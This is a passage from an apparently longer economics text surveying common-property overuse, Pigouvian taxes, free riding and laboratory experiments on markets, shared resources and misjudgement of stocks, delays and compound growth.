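A single owner chooses the best level of effort because the owner bears the whole loss when an extra day of fishing reduces the catch on other days. With ten boats, an extra day earns its owner about 9 and reduces the other nine boats' combined earnings by about 82. Pigou's remedy works here too, since a charge of 45 per day would lead the ten boats to fish for 50 days in total.

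This analysis goes back to *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954). A few years earlier, Gordon had surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in Canada, where the numbers of lobster traps and fishermen had grown substantially but the catch had not risen for years. He argued that if anyone may fish, boats keep arriving until the average return only just covers the cost. In the table, total profit heads toward this point as the number of boats grows. *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* (Karpoff, 2021) quotes Gordon's conclusion: "This is why fishermen are not wealthy". With this kind of overuse, the fish stock may survive indefinitely while the cost of the extra boats uses up nearly all the profit it could have earned.

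*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gave the problem its popular name. As Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out, Hardin did not mention Gordon, and he credited the idea to lectures that William Forster Lloyd gave in the 1830s. Hardin's herdsman adds an animal to a shared pasture because he receives the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the damage. Hardin put the gain at nearly +1 and the total damage at −1. With those exact values, one more animal makes almost no difference to the group. A tragedy occurs only if the damage is larger than the gain, as it is on the fishing ground once total effort passes 50.

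Hardin described "a pasture open to all" and drew conclusions about commons in general. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, objected that common property belongs to a group of co-owners who can keep outsiders away, so it is not "everybody's property". The co-owners may also limit one another, as English villages did when they allotted each user a fixed number of horses, cows, hogs and geese. Fish on the high seas, by contrast, belonged to nobody. The model above describes users who set no limits, so it doesn't apply to communities that govern their own commons successfully.

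Karpoff makes a related criticism. Hardin blamed freedom and a growing population, but even two boats will overfish if neither has the right to exclude the other, as the second row of the table shows. Karpoff agrees with Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop that the trouble starts when nobody can exclude anyone, but his remedy is private rights that owners can trade, while they defend ownership by the group.

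### Overuse by people who understand everything

Every boat owner in this model knows how the catch responds to effort, how many rivals there are and what each of them will do. Explaining the model to the owners would not change what they do, because each is already making the best choice available given what the others do.

An owner who holds back does little to reduce total fishing. Suppose one of the ten stops fishing permanently and gives up a profit of 83. The other nine find more fish and go out more often, so total effort falls only from 90.9 days to 90. Two American government biologists described the same problem in Alaska in 1919, in a report that Karpoff quotes. Whatever salmon a canner spares for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans", even if he understands his own long-term interest.

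Better reasoning can even make matters worse. Suppose ten owners behave as Herbert Simon described, stopping once they have a good enough living, and five days of fishing each is enough. They fish for 50 days in total and earn 250 each, three times as much as the ten owners who calculate perfectly. This is luck, because if they had needed 300 each, they would have kept adding days and earned less.

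Foresight does help when the same boats meet every season and can see how much the others fish. The owners can then agree on 50 days in total and threaten to go back to overfishing for good if anyone cheats. With ten boats, a cheat earns 756 in the first season instead of 250, and 83 a season after that. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile for an owner who values next season's income at 75% or more of this season's. This threshold rises from 53% with two boats to 96% with a hundred, so large groups need much more patience. Even patient owners may keep overfishing, because it is still each owner's best choice if everyone expects the others to do it. This makes the dilemma more like the stag hunt, in which trust matters. The agreement also depends on keeping out newcomers, who are attracted by a profitable fishing ground.

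Incentives, one of the two causes in premise 3, are therefore enough to produce harm without the other, limited understanding, though errors of judgement may well add to the damage in practice. More intelligence can't be expected to solve the problem unless it also changes what people want, what they can promise or what they have to pay. The same logic would apply to ten AI agents if each maximised its owner's profit.

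### Markets with something missing

Not every effect on a third party justifies a tax. Pigou noted that a new machine that lowers the price of cloth hurts the owners of old machines, but that buyers gain at least as much from the lower price. When markets are complete and everyone is well informed, effects that reach people only through prices cancel out in this way.

When information is imperfect or markets are missing, some of these effects generally don't cancel out. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that a government that knows no more than the traders can therefore usually improve on the market. Economists say such a market is not even *constrained* efficient.

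Suppose, for example, that 1,000 similar people belong to a health insurance scheme that pays all their medical bills. One more bottle of whisky costs $10, is worth $12 to the drinker and adds $5 to the drinker's expected medical bills. The scheme spreads that $5 over all its members, so the drinker pays only half a cent of it and buys the bottle. When everyone does this, each person gains $2 from the whisky and pays $5 more in premiums. The insurer would charge heavy drinkers more, but it can't tell who they are. A tax of $5 a bottle, with the revenue shared equally among the members, would stop these purchases and leave everyone $3 better off. The government wouldn't need to know who drinks, because it could collect the tax in the shop.

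The insurance scheme has become a kind of commons. The drinkers fully understand their situation, and a cleverer insurer would not help much, because it would still lack a fact that its customers have no reason to reveal. Hidden facts of this kind are common in insurance, lending and employment, so the conditions under which competitive markets are fully efficient seem to be the exception. Finding a tax that helps is harder than showing that one exists, because a government has to know roughly how people will respond. Greenwald and Stiglitz suggested testing particular taxes with indicators that anyone can observe.

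### Who pays for the remedy

Somebody has to campaign for, design and enforce a tax on soot or a limit on fishing. Everyone who suffers from the harm then benefits, including those who did nothing to help, whom economists call free riders. The remedy is therefore a public good. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz and Ostrom, 2002) explains that everyone has access to a public good, as with a common-pool resource, but one person's use does not leave less for others.

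Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that free riding defeats large groups in particular. Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* quotes his claim that self-interested people will not act in their common interest unless the group is quite small or there is "coercion or some other special device". Suppose a campaign for the soot tax costs $30 and would save the victims $150 in total. If four laundries share the damage equally, each would save $37.50, so any one of them would gain even by paying for the campaign alone. If six share it, each would save $25, and none of them will pay for it alone. If a thousand households share it, each would save 15 cents, and they are unlikely even to meet to discuss a campaign.

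The sociologist Pamela Oliver replied in *Paradox of Group Size* that empirical studies often find the opposite. This makes sense because larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. The soot example gives Olson's result partly because it divides a fixed amount of damage among more and more people. If each household lost $150 regardless of how many households there were, any one of a thousand would find it worthwhile to pay for a $30 campaign. Group size matters less than how each member's benefit compares with the cost of acting.

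Enforcing an agreement raises the same problem again. If the ten boats agree to fish for five days each, their profit rises from 83 to 250 apiece. But an owner who breaks the agreement while the others keep it earns 756, so the expected fine must be more than 506 to deter this. Suppose a patrol that can catch cheats costs 500 a season. Together the owners would gain 1,674 from the agreement, but each would gain only about 167, so none will hire the patrol alone. A compulsory levy would pay for the patrol, but someone would have to organise the levy.

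People do build such institutions, although this reasoning, applied strictly, implies that they hardly ever would. Pigou could already point to a British petrol duty that paid for the roads that cars wore out. The assumption of strict self-interest evidently leaves out something about how people behave, or about how they come to have governments that can tax them.

The theory is more persuasive about who will resist the soot tax. The tax costs sellers $350. If four factories share that loss equally, each loses $87.50 and has far more reason to pay a lobbyist than a household with 15 cents at stake. Coase likewise warned that regulators are fallible and subject to political pressure.

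## Laboratory experiments on markets and shared resources

Economists can't see the figures they would need to judge a real market, such as the most each buyer would pay. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns these figures and so knows in advance what price the theory predicts and how much the traders could gain.

### Students who find the right price

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), Vernon Smith divided classes of students at random into buyers and sellers of an imaginary good. Each buyer received a card showing the most they could pay for a unit, each seller received a card showing the least they could accept, and nobody saw anyone else's card. Traders called out prices to the whole room, and anyone on the other side of the market could accept. After five to ten minutes Smith closed the market and opened it again with the same cards.

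In the first test, eleven buyers had cards from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers had cards with the same values. Supply meets demand at $2 with six trades, which together gain the traders $7.50. The rules don't guarantee this outcome. As Smith pointed out, each buyer could trade with the seller whose card had the same value, which would result in eleven trades and no gain.

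| Period | Trades | Average price | Spread of prices around $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% |

Prices moved strongly toward the predicted level in eight of the ten tests. In one of them, the average price rose from $5.29 to $10.90 by the fourth period, close to the predicted $10.75. Smith used a few dozen traders at most, mostly unpaid, and no auctioneer of the kind Walras imagined. Every contract was binding, even at a bad price, and traders corrected their mistakes on the next trade or in the next period.

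This is good evidence for premise 1, though from an easy case. Smith's traders dealt in one good with fixed values, so the income effects that make prices cycle in Scarf's economy could not arise.

In one of the two tests that went wrong, only sellers could quote prices, as in an ordinary shop. Five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80 in the first period for a good whose predicted price was $2.25, then watched others buy it for as little as $2. They refused high offers from then on, and prices stayed below the predicted level until Smith let buyers quote prices too. In the other test, every seller had the same minimum price, $3.10, and the sellers held out for about 20 cents more. When Smith later repeated this design, paying traders their profits in cash plus 5 cents per trade, every trade was at $3.10 by the third period.

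Cleverer traders did not always do better. A graduate class in economic theory kept its prices within about 1% of the predicted price while conditions stayed the same. When Smith raised demand, the class paid $3.68 on average, well above the new equilibrium of $3.45, and two sellers whose costs were above the equilibrium price still sold.

The rules of trade seem to matter a great deal. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, describe an earlier experiment in which Edward Chamberlin had students walk around and bargain in pairs. Prices fluctuated, and the students captured only a fraction of the possible gains from trade. Smith's students were no wiser, but they heard every bid and could try again.

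### Traders with no strategy

In 1993, Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder tested an extreme version of this idea by replacing the students with computer programs that bid at random. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had twelve traders, and there were five patterns of supply and demand. The programs submitted random whole-number prices between 1 and 200, had no memory and did not learn. One type could make any bid, even one that would lose money, while the other could not bid more than a unit was worth to it or ask less than the unit cost. Gode and Sunder also ran the same markets with graduate business students.

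They measured success by the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtained. The students obtained about 99%, and so did the random programs that could not trade at a loss. The programs without this limit obtained about 90%.

For example, suppose a seller asks 50. A program that values the good at 150 bids a random number between 1 and 150, so it bids 50 or more about two times out of three. A program that values the good at 60 bids a random number between 1 and 60, so it bids 50 or more less than one time in five. The good therefore tends to go to the program that values it more, even though neither program has any information about the other.

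In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, Gode and Sunder (1997) later worked out which rules do this. A market can waste possible gains when people trade at a loss, which the freedom to refuse a bad price prevents. It can also waste them when people fail to make a profitable deal, and repeated chances to bid reduce this waste. Gains are lost too when a trader who should have stayed out takes the place of one who should have traded, and public bids, with priority for the best price, limit this. Much of the market's intelligence is in its rules, in the fairly literal sense that when the highest bid wins, the rule picks out the buyer who offers the most without any buyer having to compare the bids.

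*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that when traders name random prices, the average price can be far from equilibrium unless supply and demand are roughly mirror images, and that simple probability predicts the size of the error. Suppose there are plenty of sellers, each with a cost of 50, and a few buyers who value the good at 150. The equilibrium price is 50, because sellers should undercut one another until they reach it. Random sellers ask anything from 50 to 200, so nearly every trade takes place above 50, and prices don't get closer to 50 over time because the traders don't learn. Each trade still yields the full gain of 100, so the market is perfectly efficient even though prices stay above equilibrium.

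This resembles Smith's test with identical sellers, in which students reached the predicted price once they had cash at stake. Cliff and Bruten gave each of their programs a target profit margin, which it adjusted in response to other traders' bids and offers. Markets of these slightly more capable programs came much closer to the human results.

Gjerstad and Shachat go further and argue that prices in the original simulations did not converge at all. The typical standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for the random programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a program that learned from past bids which prices others would accept.

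They also object to what Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint. The organisers of a market can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but not from paying more than the good is worth to her, because they don't know what it is worth to her. The refusal to trade at a loss therefore has to come from the trader, and the programs that lacked it did worse. The objection seems right, but it is still surprising that traders who know only their own values can capture nearly all the gains from trade under good rules. Stable prices also require traders to have some memory. Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, likewise concludes that some market outcomes are robust while others depend on how intelligent the traders are.

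Good market rules do not always produce efficient outcomes. Ladley reports that random traders still reach efficient outcomes when they exchange two goods for each other, but that efficiency drops when they take part in several linked markets. Charles Holt notes in a commentary on Smith's experiments that markets perform even worse when people can hold and resell the asset. In a common experimental design, an asset pays a dividend each period, so its value falls as fewer dividends remain. People often pay more than the asset is worth for much of the session, and then the price crashes.

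### A market that makes its own traders poorer

An efficiency of 99% measures only the traders' gains. In *Externalities and Corrective Policies in Experimental Markets*, Charles Plott (1983) built a harm into the market to test whether traders would take it into account. Six buyers and six sellers traded for cash under rules much like Smith's. Each person also had a table showing how much money they would lose as the total number of trades rose. When trading was heavy, one more trade cost each of the twelve people about 4 cents, or nearly 50 cents in total. The buyer and seller who made the trade kept their profit, and each received a 5-cent commission.

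If people ignore the damage to others, the theory predicts 24 trades at $2.44, but 13 trades would be best for the group. From the third period on, both unregulated groups made at least 24 trades in every period, at average prices within 3 cents of the prediction. Plott then tried three remedies, with two groups for each.

| Arrangement | Trades per period | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
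| No policy | About 24 | −44.5% |
| Limit of 13 trades, first come, first served | 13 | 34.4% |
| Tax on each sale | About 13 | 93.3% |
| 13 licences that people could buy and sell | About 13 | 98.3% |

The negative figure means that the traders themselves would have been better off if nobody had traded. In the soot example, by contrast, trade without a tax still produced a net gain.

The limit on trades stopped the excess but didn't select the right traders. People rushed to make a deal before the thirteenth trade, Plott broke ties with random numbers, and sellers with high costs often got in ahead of sellers with low costs. A tax or a licence put a price on the damage from each trade. High-cost sellers then dropped out by themselves, and the market, which had previously failed to limit the damage, did so very well. Plott calculated that the licences would have produced at most 46% of the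 possible gain if people had been unable to resell them.

Everyone could see from the table what extra trades would cost them, but Plott reports that this awareness made "no perceptible difference in behaviour". This suggests that incentives, rather than ignorance, caused the damage. The result depends on a rule that nobody could speak except to make or accept a bid, so the traders could not bargain as Coase described or agree on a limit.

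Some of the comparisons between policies are less reliable. Many of the people who traded licences had taken part in such experiments before, while those who faced the tax had not, so the difference between 93% and 98% may not be due to the policies. Plott also set the tax using exact knowledge of the damage, which no government has.

Plott compared what each person earned under each policy to see which one a majority would vote for out of self-interest. The limit on trades would have beaten the licences by six votes to five and tied with the tax, although it was the least efficient of the three. So a group may not choose the best remedy even when its own members suffer all the harm.

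### Whether trading makes people care less

Plott's traders harmed one another, but in many real markets the victims are outsiders, and a trader who feels for them might hold back even without a tax. Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tested whether trading weakens this restraint. Their subjects could save a laboratory mouse or take money and let it die. According to Legal Planet's *On our reading list market framing and morality* (2013), subjects first saw pictures of a mouse and a video of one dying. Their choices determined whether real mice lived, because these were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, and the experimenters bought and cared for the ones that subjects saved.

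In an experiment by Falk and Szech, just over 45% of the people who decided alone took €10 and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. According to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013), 72% were willing to make such a deal for €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76%, and the average price of a mouse's life fell to €5.10. Falk and Szech found only small differences between the settings when the choice was not a moral one.

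The larger market gave its sellers an excuse that people deciding alone did not have. If two of the nine sellers refused, the other seven could still supply all seven buyers. A seller who refused might save one mouse, but a buyer could then trade with another seller, much as a salmon canner who spared fish left them for his competitors. The low price is also weak evidence about the average seller, because the people who are willing to trade set it, and competition among them pushes it down.

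Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, rejected the whole interpretation. They pointed out that the pairs were bargaining over how to divide a sum of money, whatever the experimenters called the two roles, and argued that the data support the opposite conclusion.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020; final version 2023) made a more damaging criticism, based on new data. In the mouse experiment, people chose only once when alone but ten times in the market, and Falk and Szech used each seller's lowest acceptable price over all ten rounds. That alone could create a difference between the two conditions. If a person has a one in ten chance of giving in each time, the chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

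Bartling and colleagues therefore ran four versions of the experiment, with and without a market, and with one round or ten. Subjects could either take a share of 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters give 60 francs to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In a separate check, 61 of 62 people expected most others to call taking the money inappropriate. When Bartling and colleagues compared a single private choice with ten rounds of trading, they found the same gap as Falk and Szech. When they compared versions that differed only in the number of rounds or only in whether there was a market, they found that the gap came from repetition rather than the market.

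This is a strong reply on the question of cause, but it is less reassuring in practice because people in business face the same temptation repeatedly. It also leaves open whether repetition weakens a person's values or only gives a wavering person more chances to give in.

To address doubts about relying on any one design, Christoph Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and Moral Behavior*, invited research teams to propose experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They chose 45 of the 95 proposals at random and ran them online with more than 18,000 people. On average across the designs, competition made behavior slightly less moral, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The true effect varied a great deal between designs, so a single experiment, such as the one with mice or the one with leprosy patients, is a poor guide to the general effect.

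Deckers, Falk and colleagues measured personality, ability and moral choices, and found some evidence that only fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, specifically counteracted the effect of markets on morals. This finding depends on the effect being real, which Bartling and colleagues dispute.

Premise 3 does not depend on how this argument is resolved. Nearly half of the people who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for €10, and Plott's traders caused harm without any sign that trading had changed their values. Markets can cause a lot of harm without changing people's values.

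### Talking, fining and a target that everyone knows

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, gave people who shared a resource two things that Plott's traders lacked, conversation and the power to punish. Eight students each received 25 tokens a round. A token earned 5 cents in a safe investment. In the shared one, X tokens earned the group

23X − 0.25X²

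cents, which the members divided in proportion to what each had put in. This is the fishing ground from the earlier model with different numbers. The group does best with 36 tokens in the shared investment, which earns 324 cents more than the same tokens would earn in the safe one. If each student thinks only of himself and calculates correctly, each puts in 8. The total is then 64, and the extra gain falls to 128 cents, or 40% of the maximum.

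| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine one another without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Groups that could do neither did even worse than selfish calculation predicts. Part of the reason may be poor judgement, since people in other experiments overuse a resource they alone own. The effect of talk is harder to reconcile with selfish calculation. Promises were not binding and the game had an end, so a purely selfish student should have agreed to anything and then broken the agreement, but many students kept their word.

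Students paid to fine each other, although strictly self-interested people would each have left it to someone else, the same free-rider problem that arose in hiring the fishing patrol. When groups could not talk, the fees and fines cost more than the better behaviour was worth, and these groups ended up poorer than groups with no power to punish. Fines worked well when a group had discussed the problem and chosen them. Those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, which probably explains part of the 90%. Ostrom's field studies describe fishing and farming communities that make similar arrangements for themselves.

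*The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (Manfred Milinski and colleagues, 2008) used a game designed to resemble climate change more closely. Six students started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, everyone risked losing that money, with a probability the group knew from the start. Each student's fair share of the target was €20, which left €20 to take home.

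| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Expected money for each person if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

With a 10% risk, the failures were no tragedy, because the students could expect to keep more money by ignoring the target than by meeting it. With a 90% risk, the game is a stag hunt. If the other five pay €20 each, the sixth does far better by paying too, since keeping all €40 would mean a 90% chance of losing it. Half the groups still failed, even though everyone knew the facts and nobody had to sacrifice anything for the others' benefit. These groups generally came fairly close to the target, so their members paid most of the money needed and then probably lost what they had left. The students could not talk, so they had to guess from past payments whether the others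 would pay their share.

Milinski's result is a coordination failure in the strict sense, while Plott's traders and Ostrom's students faced a situation closer to the fishing game. Both kinds of harm therefore occur among well-informed people who have no ill will toward each other.

### From students to industries and states

Plott argued that simple laboratory markets are useful for screening out bad theories. If a theory fails in a market with twelve people and one good, there is little reason to trust its predictions about an economy. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a theory can be right about a simple case and leave out what matters in a complicated one.

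The results on trading rules have the best support outside the laboratory. Ladley describes work by Doyne Farmer and colleagues, who modelled the London Stock Exchange as a stream of random orders. The model explained 96% of the variation in the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which suggests that the rules of the exchange largely determine this gap. But a model of random orders can't explain why investors think a company is worth buying.

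The small sums in these experiments are a reasonable worry, and Smith's work shows that money can change the result, since his identical sellers stopped holding out when they were paid a few cents a trade. Larger stakes could push behaviour either way. A person who would accept €10 to have a mouse killed might refuse €10,000 to poison a river, while the manager of a chemical plant might cause harm for a whole industry's profits that no student would cause for pocket money.

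Several features of the laboratory make cooperation look easier than it is. Eight students can all talk in one room, and no newcomers arrive to share the profits of their restraint. Milinski's groups knew the exact target and risk, which governments don't know for the climate. Each student had the same wealth and the same fair share, while states argue at length over what a fair share is. The students also risked their own money rather than that of later generations.

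Other features of these experiments make cooperation look harder. Strangers who meet for an hour have no reputation to protect, no courts and no history of keeping agreements. Plott's traders would presumably have done better if he had let them talk, since the students in Ostrom's experiments did better when they could.

A student who spares the mouse gives up only €10, but a company that spares a river may have to charge more than its rivals, lose customers and shrink, so that over the years less scrupulous companies do a growing share of the business. People in real markets also buy very unequal amounts. Stefan Gössling and Andreas Humpe found in 2020 that 12% of adults in the United States took 68% of all flights. In an experiment where everyone may trade one unit, each person's choice has the same effect on the total. In aviation, emissions would still be large even if most people flew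 rarely or never.

For industries inside one country, the taxes and licences Plott tested are realistic options because a government can impose them. States have no government above them, so they are closer to the students in Ostrom's experiments, who had to agree on fines before anyone could collect them.

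## Laboratory experiments on the limits of individual judgement

Plott's traders could look up what each extra trade would cost the group, and they still traded too much. Giving them this information ruled out ignorance, so the experiment could study incentives. An experimenter can instead remove competing incentives and study judgement by giving one person the whole resource. Nobody else can then take what the owner leaves, so any overuse has to come from the owner's own judgement.

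### One owner with too many boats

Erling Moxnes reported an experiment with a simulated fishery in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998). Eighty-three people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each worked alone, managing their own copy of the same unfished stock. On average they built 60% too much fishing capacity and drew the stock down to 15% below its best level.

In the earlier model of a fishing ground, four rival owners who understand the fishery perfectly fish for 80 days when 50 would be best, which is also 60% too much. The comparison is rough, because boats can stay in port and so capacity isn't the same as days at sea. Still, one person's misjudgement led to about as large an excess as rivalry among the four owners.

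This mistake is easy to make when a stock has never been fished. Suppose a fishing ground holds 1,000 tonnes of fish, and the fish multiply fastest, by 100 tonnes a year, when 500 tonnes are left. An owner who fishes the stock down to 500 tonnes over five years catches about 167 tonnes a year, of which 100 come from the original stock and about 67 from new growth. After that, the ground can yield 100 tonnes a year, so a fleet built for the first five years is two thirds bigger than it needs to be.

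Boat owners, regulators and fishery researchers all took part in the experiment. According to Moxnes in *The Tragedy of Overshoots*, their decisions were consistent with a simple rule of buying more boats if profits are growing. Profits were large and still rising when expansion should have stopped, while information about the growth of the fish was uncertain.

### Too many reindeer

The experiment in Moxnes's *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* began after reindeer in the Norwegian county of West Finnmark had overgrazed the lichen they eat in winter. Forty-eight people each set reindeer quotas for twelve years, aiming to earn as much as possible over the long run. The best plan was worth 1,184 million kroner. The average participant earned 29% of that, half earned less than 10%, and every participant kept too many animals. Those who received exact figures for how fast lichen regrows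 earned 43% of the maximum, while the others earned 15%. Giving participants a description of how the system works made no significant difference.

Moxnes's *Are advice adhered to?* describes a simpler version that shows the error more clearly. Each person takes charge of 1,850 reindeer and a pasture with lichen 24.4 mm thick, and tries to reach the largest sustainable herd as soon as possible. Each animal eats 0.004 mm of the pasture's lichen a year. Lichen grows fastest when it is 30 mm thick, adding 5 mm a year, which is enough to feed 1,250 animals.

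| Herd in the first year | Lichen eaten | Lichen grown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,850 (no cut) | 7.4 mm | 4.8 mm | −2.6 mm |
| 1,701 (students' average) | 6.8 mm | 4.8 mm | −2.0 mm |
| About 1,200 | 4.8 mm | 4.8 mm | 0 |
| 0 (best plan) | 0 | 4.8 mm | +4.8 mm |

The 33 students in the second row cut the herd, but the lichen kept shrinking. Anyone who expects fewer reindeer to mean more lichen straight away will be baffled by this and may conclude that the cut was a mistake. The best plan is to remove all the reindeer for one year, then keep 1,056 in the second year and 1,250 in the third. After ten years the students' lichen averaged 12 mm.

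Moxnes then gave other participants conflicting advice from two experts. One told them to keep 1,800 animals and wait. The other recommended the best plan, either as an "activist" who blamed the previous owner's greed or as a "systems analyst" who explained that grazing had exceeded growth. First-year herds averaged 1,240 with the activist and 1,450 with the analyst, both better than 1,701 but still far from zero. The activist's argument was worse, because greed is a poor explanation when the owner bears the whole loss, but it had more influence. The analyst mainly helped students who had just had 9 to 15 hours of teaching on such systems.

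However, ignorance doesn't always lead to overuse. In *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009) gave 121 people sole control of a resource that behaved like a fish stock, and paid them according to how much they harvested over 100 decisions. They also worked out how well a careful rule would do with the same information.

| What the owner knew | Careful rule's share of the maximum | People's average share |
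|---|---|---|
| How the stock grows, and its exact size | 100% | 87% |
| How the stock grows, and its size to within 25% | Nearly 100% | 73% |
| The exact size only | 99% | 66% |
| The size to within 25% only | 85% | 40% |

In the last row, people lost 15 percentage points because they lacked information and another 45 because of how they used the information they had. But 27 of these 30 people harvested too little. They started with a full stock and could harvest it without first building a fleet. So ignorance alone probably doesn't explain the overuse in Moxnes's experiments. That overuse seems to arise when decisions take effect slowly, or when decline is already under way and people underestimate the cut needed to stop it.

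### Beer that is already on its way

People who share a goal can also fail because of delays. In the beer distribution game, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed to teach management, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next and waits several weeks for it. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order for a case costs $1, and the team tries to keep its total cost down. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5. Only the retailer sees this change, and the players may not discuss their plans.

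In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987, published as a journal article in 1989), Sterman analysed 11 teams of students and executives. Their costs averaged ten times those a good ordering rule would have produced with the same information. Weekly customer orders rose by four cases, but factory orders rose from four to an average peak of 32. Backlogs reached 35 cases on average, and unsold stock reached 40 some weeks later.

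The main cause was that players neglected orders they had already placed. Suppose a wholesaler is 12 cases short and delivery takes three weeks. She orders 12. She is still 12 short the next week and the week after, so she orders 12 more each time. When all 36 cases have arrived, she has 24 too many. She stops ordering, and her supplier's sales collapse. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes. On average, players took account of only 34% of the beer on its way to them. One factory manager ignored it entirely and ended up with 69 cases, while another counted all of it and reduced the swings instead of amplifying them.

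After the game, most players blamed the customers. Asked to sketch customer demand, they drew it rising steeply and then collapsing, when it had risen once and stayed there. Blaming the customers slows learning, because players try to forecast demand better instead of changing how they order. Better knowledge of demand does not remove the problem. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, told every player how likely each level of demand was, and the swings in orders persisted.

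The game has no prices, but even in a real market, prices often can't show people that enough supply is coming. Sterman points out that in farming, construction and electronics, the projects already under way are scattered among competitors who know little of each other's plans. A farmer can see from a high pork price that pork is scarce today, but not how many piglets other farmers have started to raise. Even if each farmer keeps perfect track of his own animals, together they can raise too many. Knowledge of the coming supply is dispersed in just the way Hayek described, but today's price does not bring it together.

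### Bathtubs and compound growth

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air much as water does in a bathtub. If 10 litres a minute run in and 5 drain out, the tub gains 5 litres a minute. If the inflow is cut to 8 litres, the tub still gains 3 litres a minute, and the water stops rising only when the inflow is down to 5. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and oceans and plants absorb about half of it. Holding emissions steady would therefore add about 20 billion tonnes to the air every year. Emissions would have to fall by about half to stop the rise, and then keep falling, because oceans and plants absorb less once the concentration levels off.

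John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney (2007) showed MIT graduate students a scenario in which the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere levels off by 2100, and asked them to draw the emissions that would produce it. The concentration holds steady only when emissions equal the amount removed from the atmosphere, but 84% of the students drew emissions that broke this rule. Nearly two thirds thought the concentration could hold steady while emissions stayed above removal. Many gave emissions the same shape as the concentration, so that both rose and then levelled off. A voter who reasons this way can sincerely want a stable climate and still support waiting, because they believe cuts will work as soon as people make them.

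People make a related mistake with more familiar statistics. Spiller (2019) found that people who saw American employment from 2007 to 2013 as jobs gained or lost judged President Obama's first-year effect on the economy favourably, while people who saw the same data as total jobs judged it unfavourably. Job losses were shrinking during that year, but the total number of jobs was still falling.

People also underestimate compound growth. The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 nearly triples at each step. Someone who adds the latest increase, 93, five more times expects it to reach 613, but it reaches about 22,000. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) asked people to extend series that grow in this way. It was not unusual for two thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct figure, and neither instruction about exponential growth nor daily experience of it improved their answers. This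 bias leaves people little time to react. A fleet that doubles every five years and reaches the limit of its fishing ground in year 40 is at only half that limit in year 35.

### Better displays, experience and simple rules

Some of these errors come from the way experimenters present the problem. *Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems* repeated the reindeer task with an interactive display of how lichen grows, and people misjudged the pasture less from their first attempt onward. In *Misperceptions of Global Climate Change*, Moxnes and Saysel tried several ways of explaining the carbon dioxide problem to 251 students. A visual analogy and feedback helped, but two other kinds of information did not.

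Practice helps most when results come quickly. Hardly anyone overfills a glass from a tap, because the water appears at once. Alcohol takes longer to pass from the stomach into the rest of the body, and in a simulation that Moxnes describes, high school students who had to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.8 grams per litre overshot it by 86% on average. In the fishery experiment, even people with careers in the industry overinvested. Weak motivation may explain some of the errors, since students in the reindeer experiment competed for a symbolic prize and players of the beer game bet a dollar each. However, Sterman cites several experiments in which larger rewards did not improve performance.

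The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to comparing people's decisions with an ideal plan, because nobody can calculate one outside the laboratory. He adds that a simple rule may beat an elaborate method. One such rule for investors is to divide money equally among all the available assets. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues (2009) tested 14 more sophisticated models against this rule on seven datasets, and none was consistently better, largely because such models must estimate many quantities from a limited history. Vernon Smith likewise emphasised that people in his markets reached efficient outcomes without understanding how. Gigerenzer and Smith both use the term ecological rationality for the idea that how good a rule is depends on the surroundings in which people use it.

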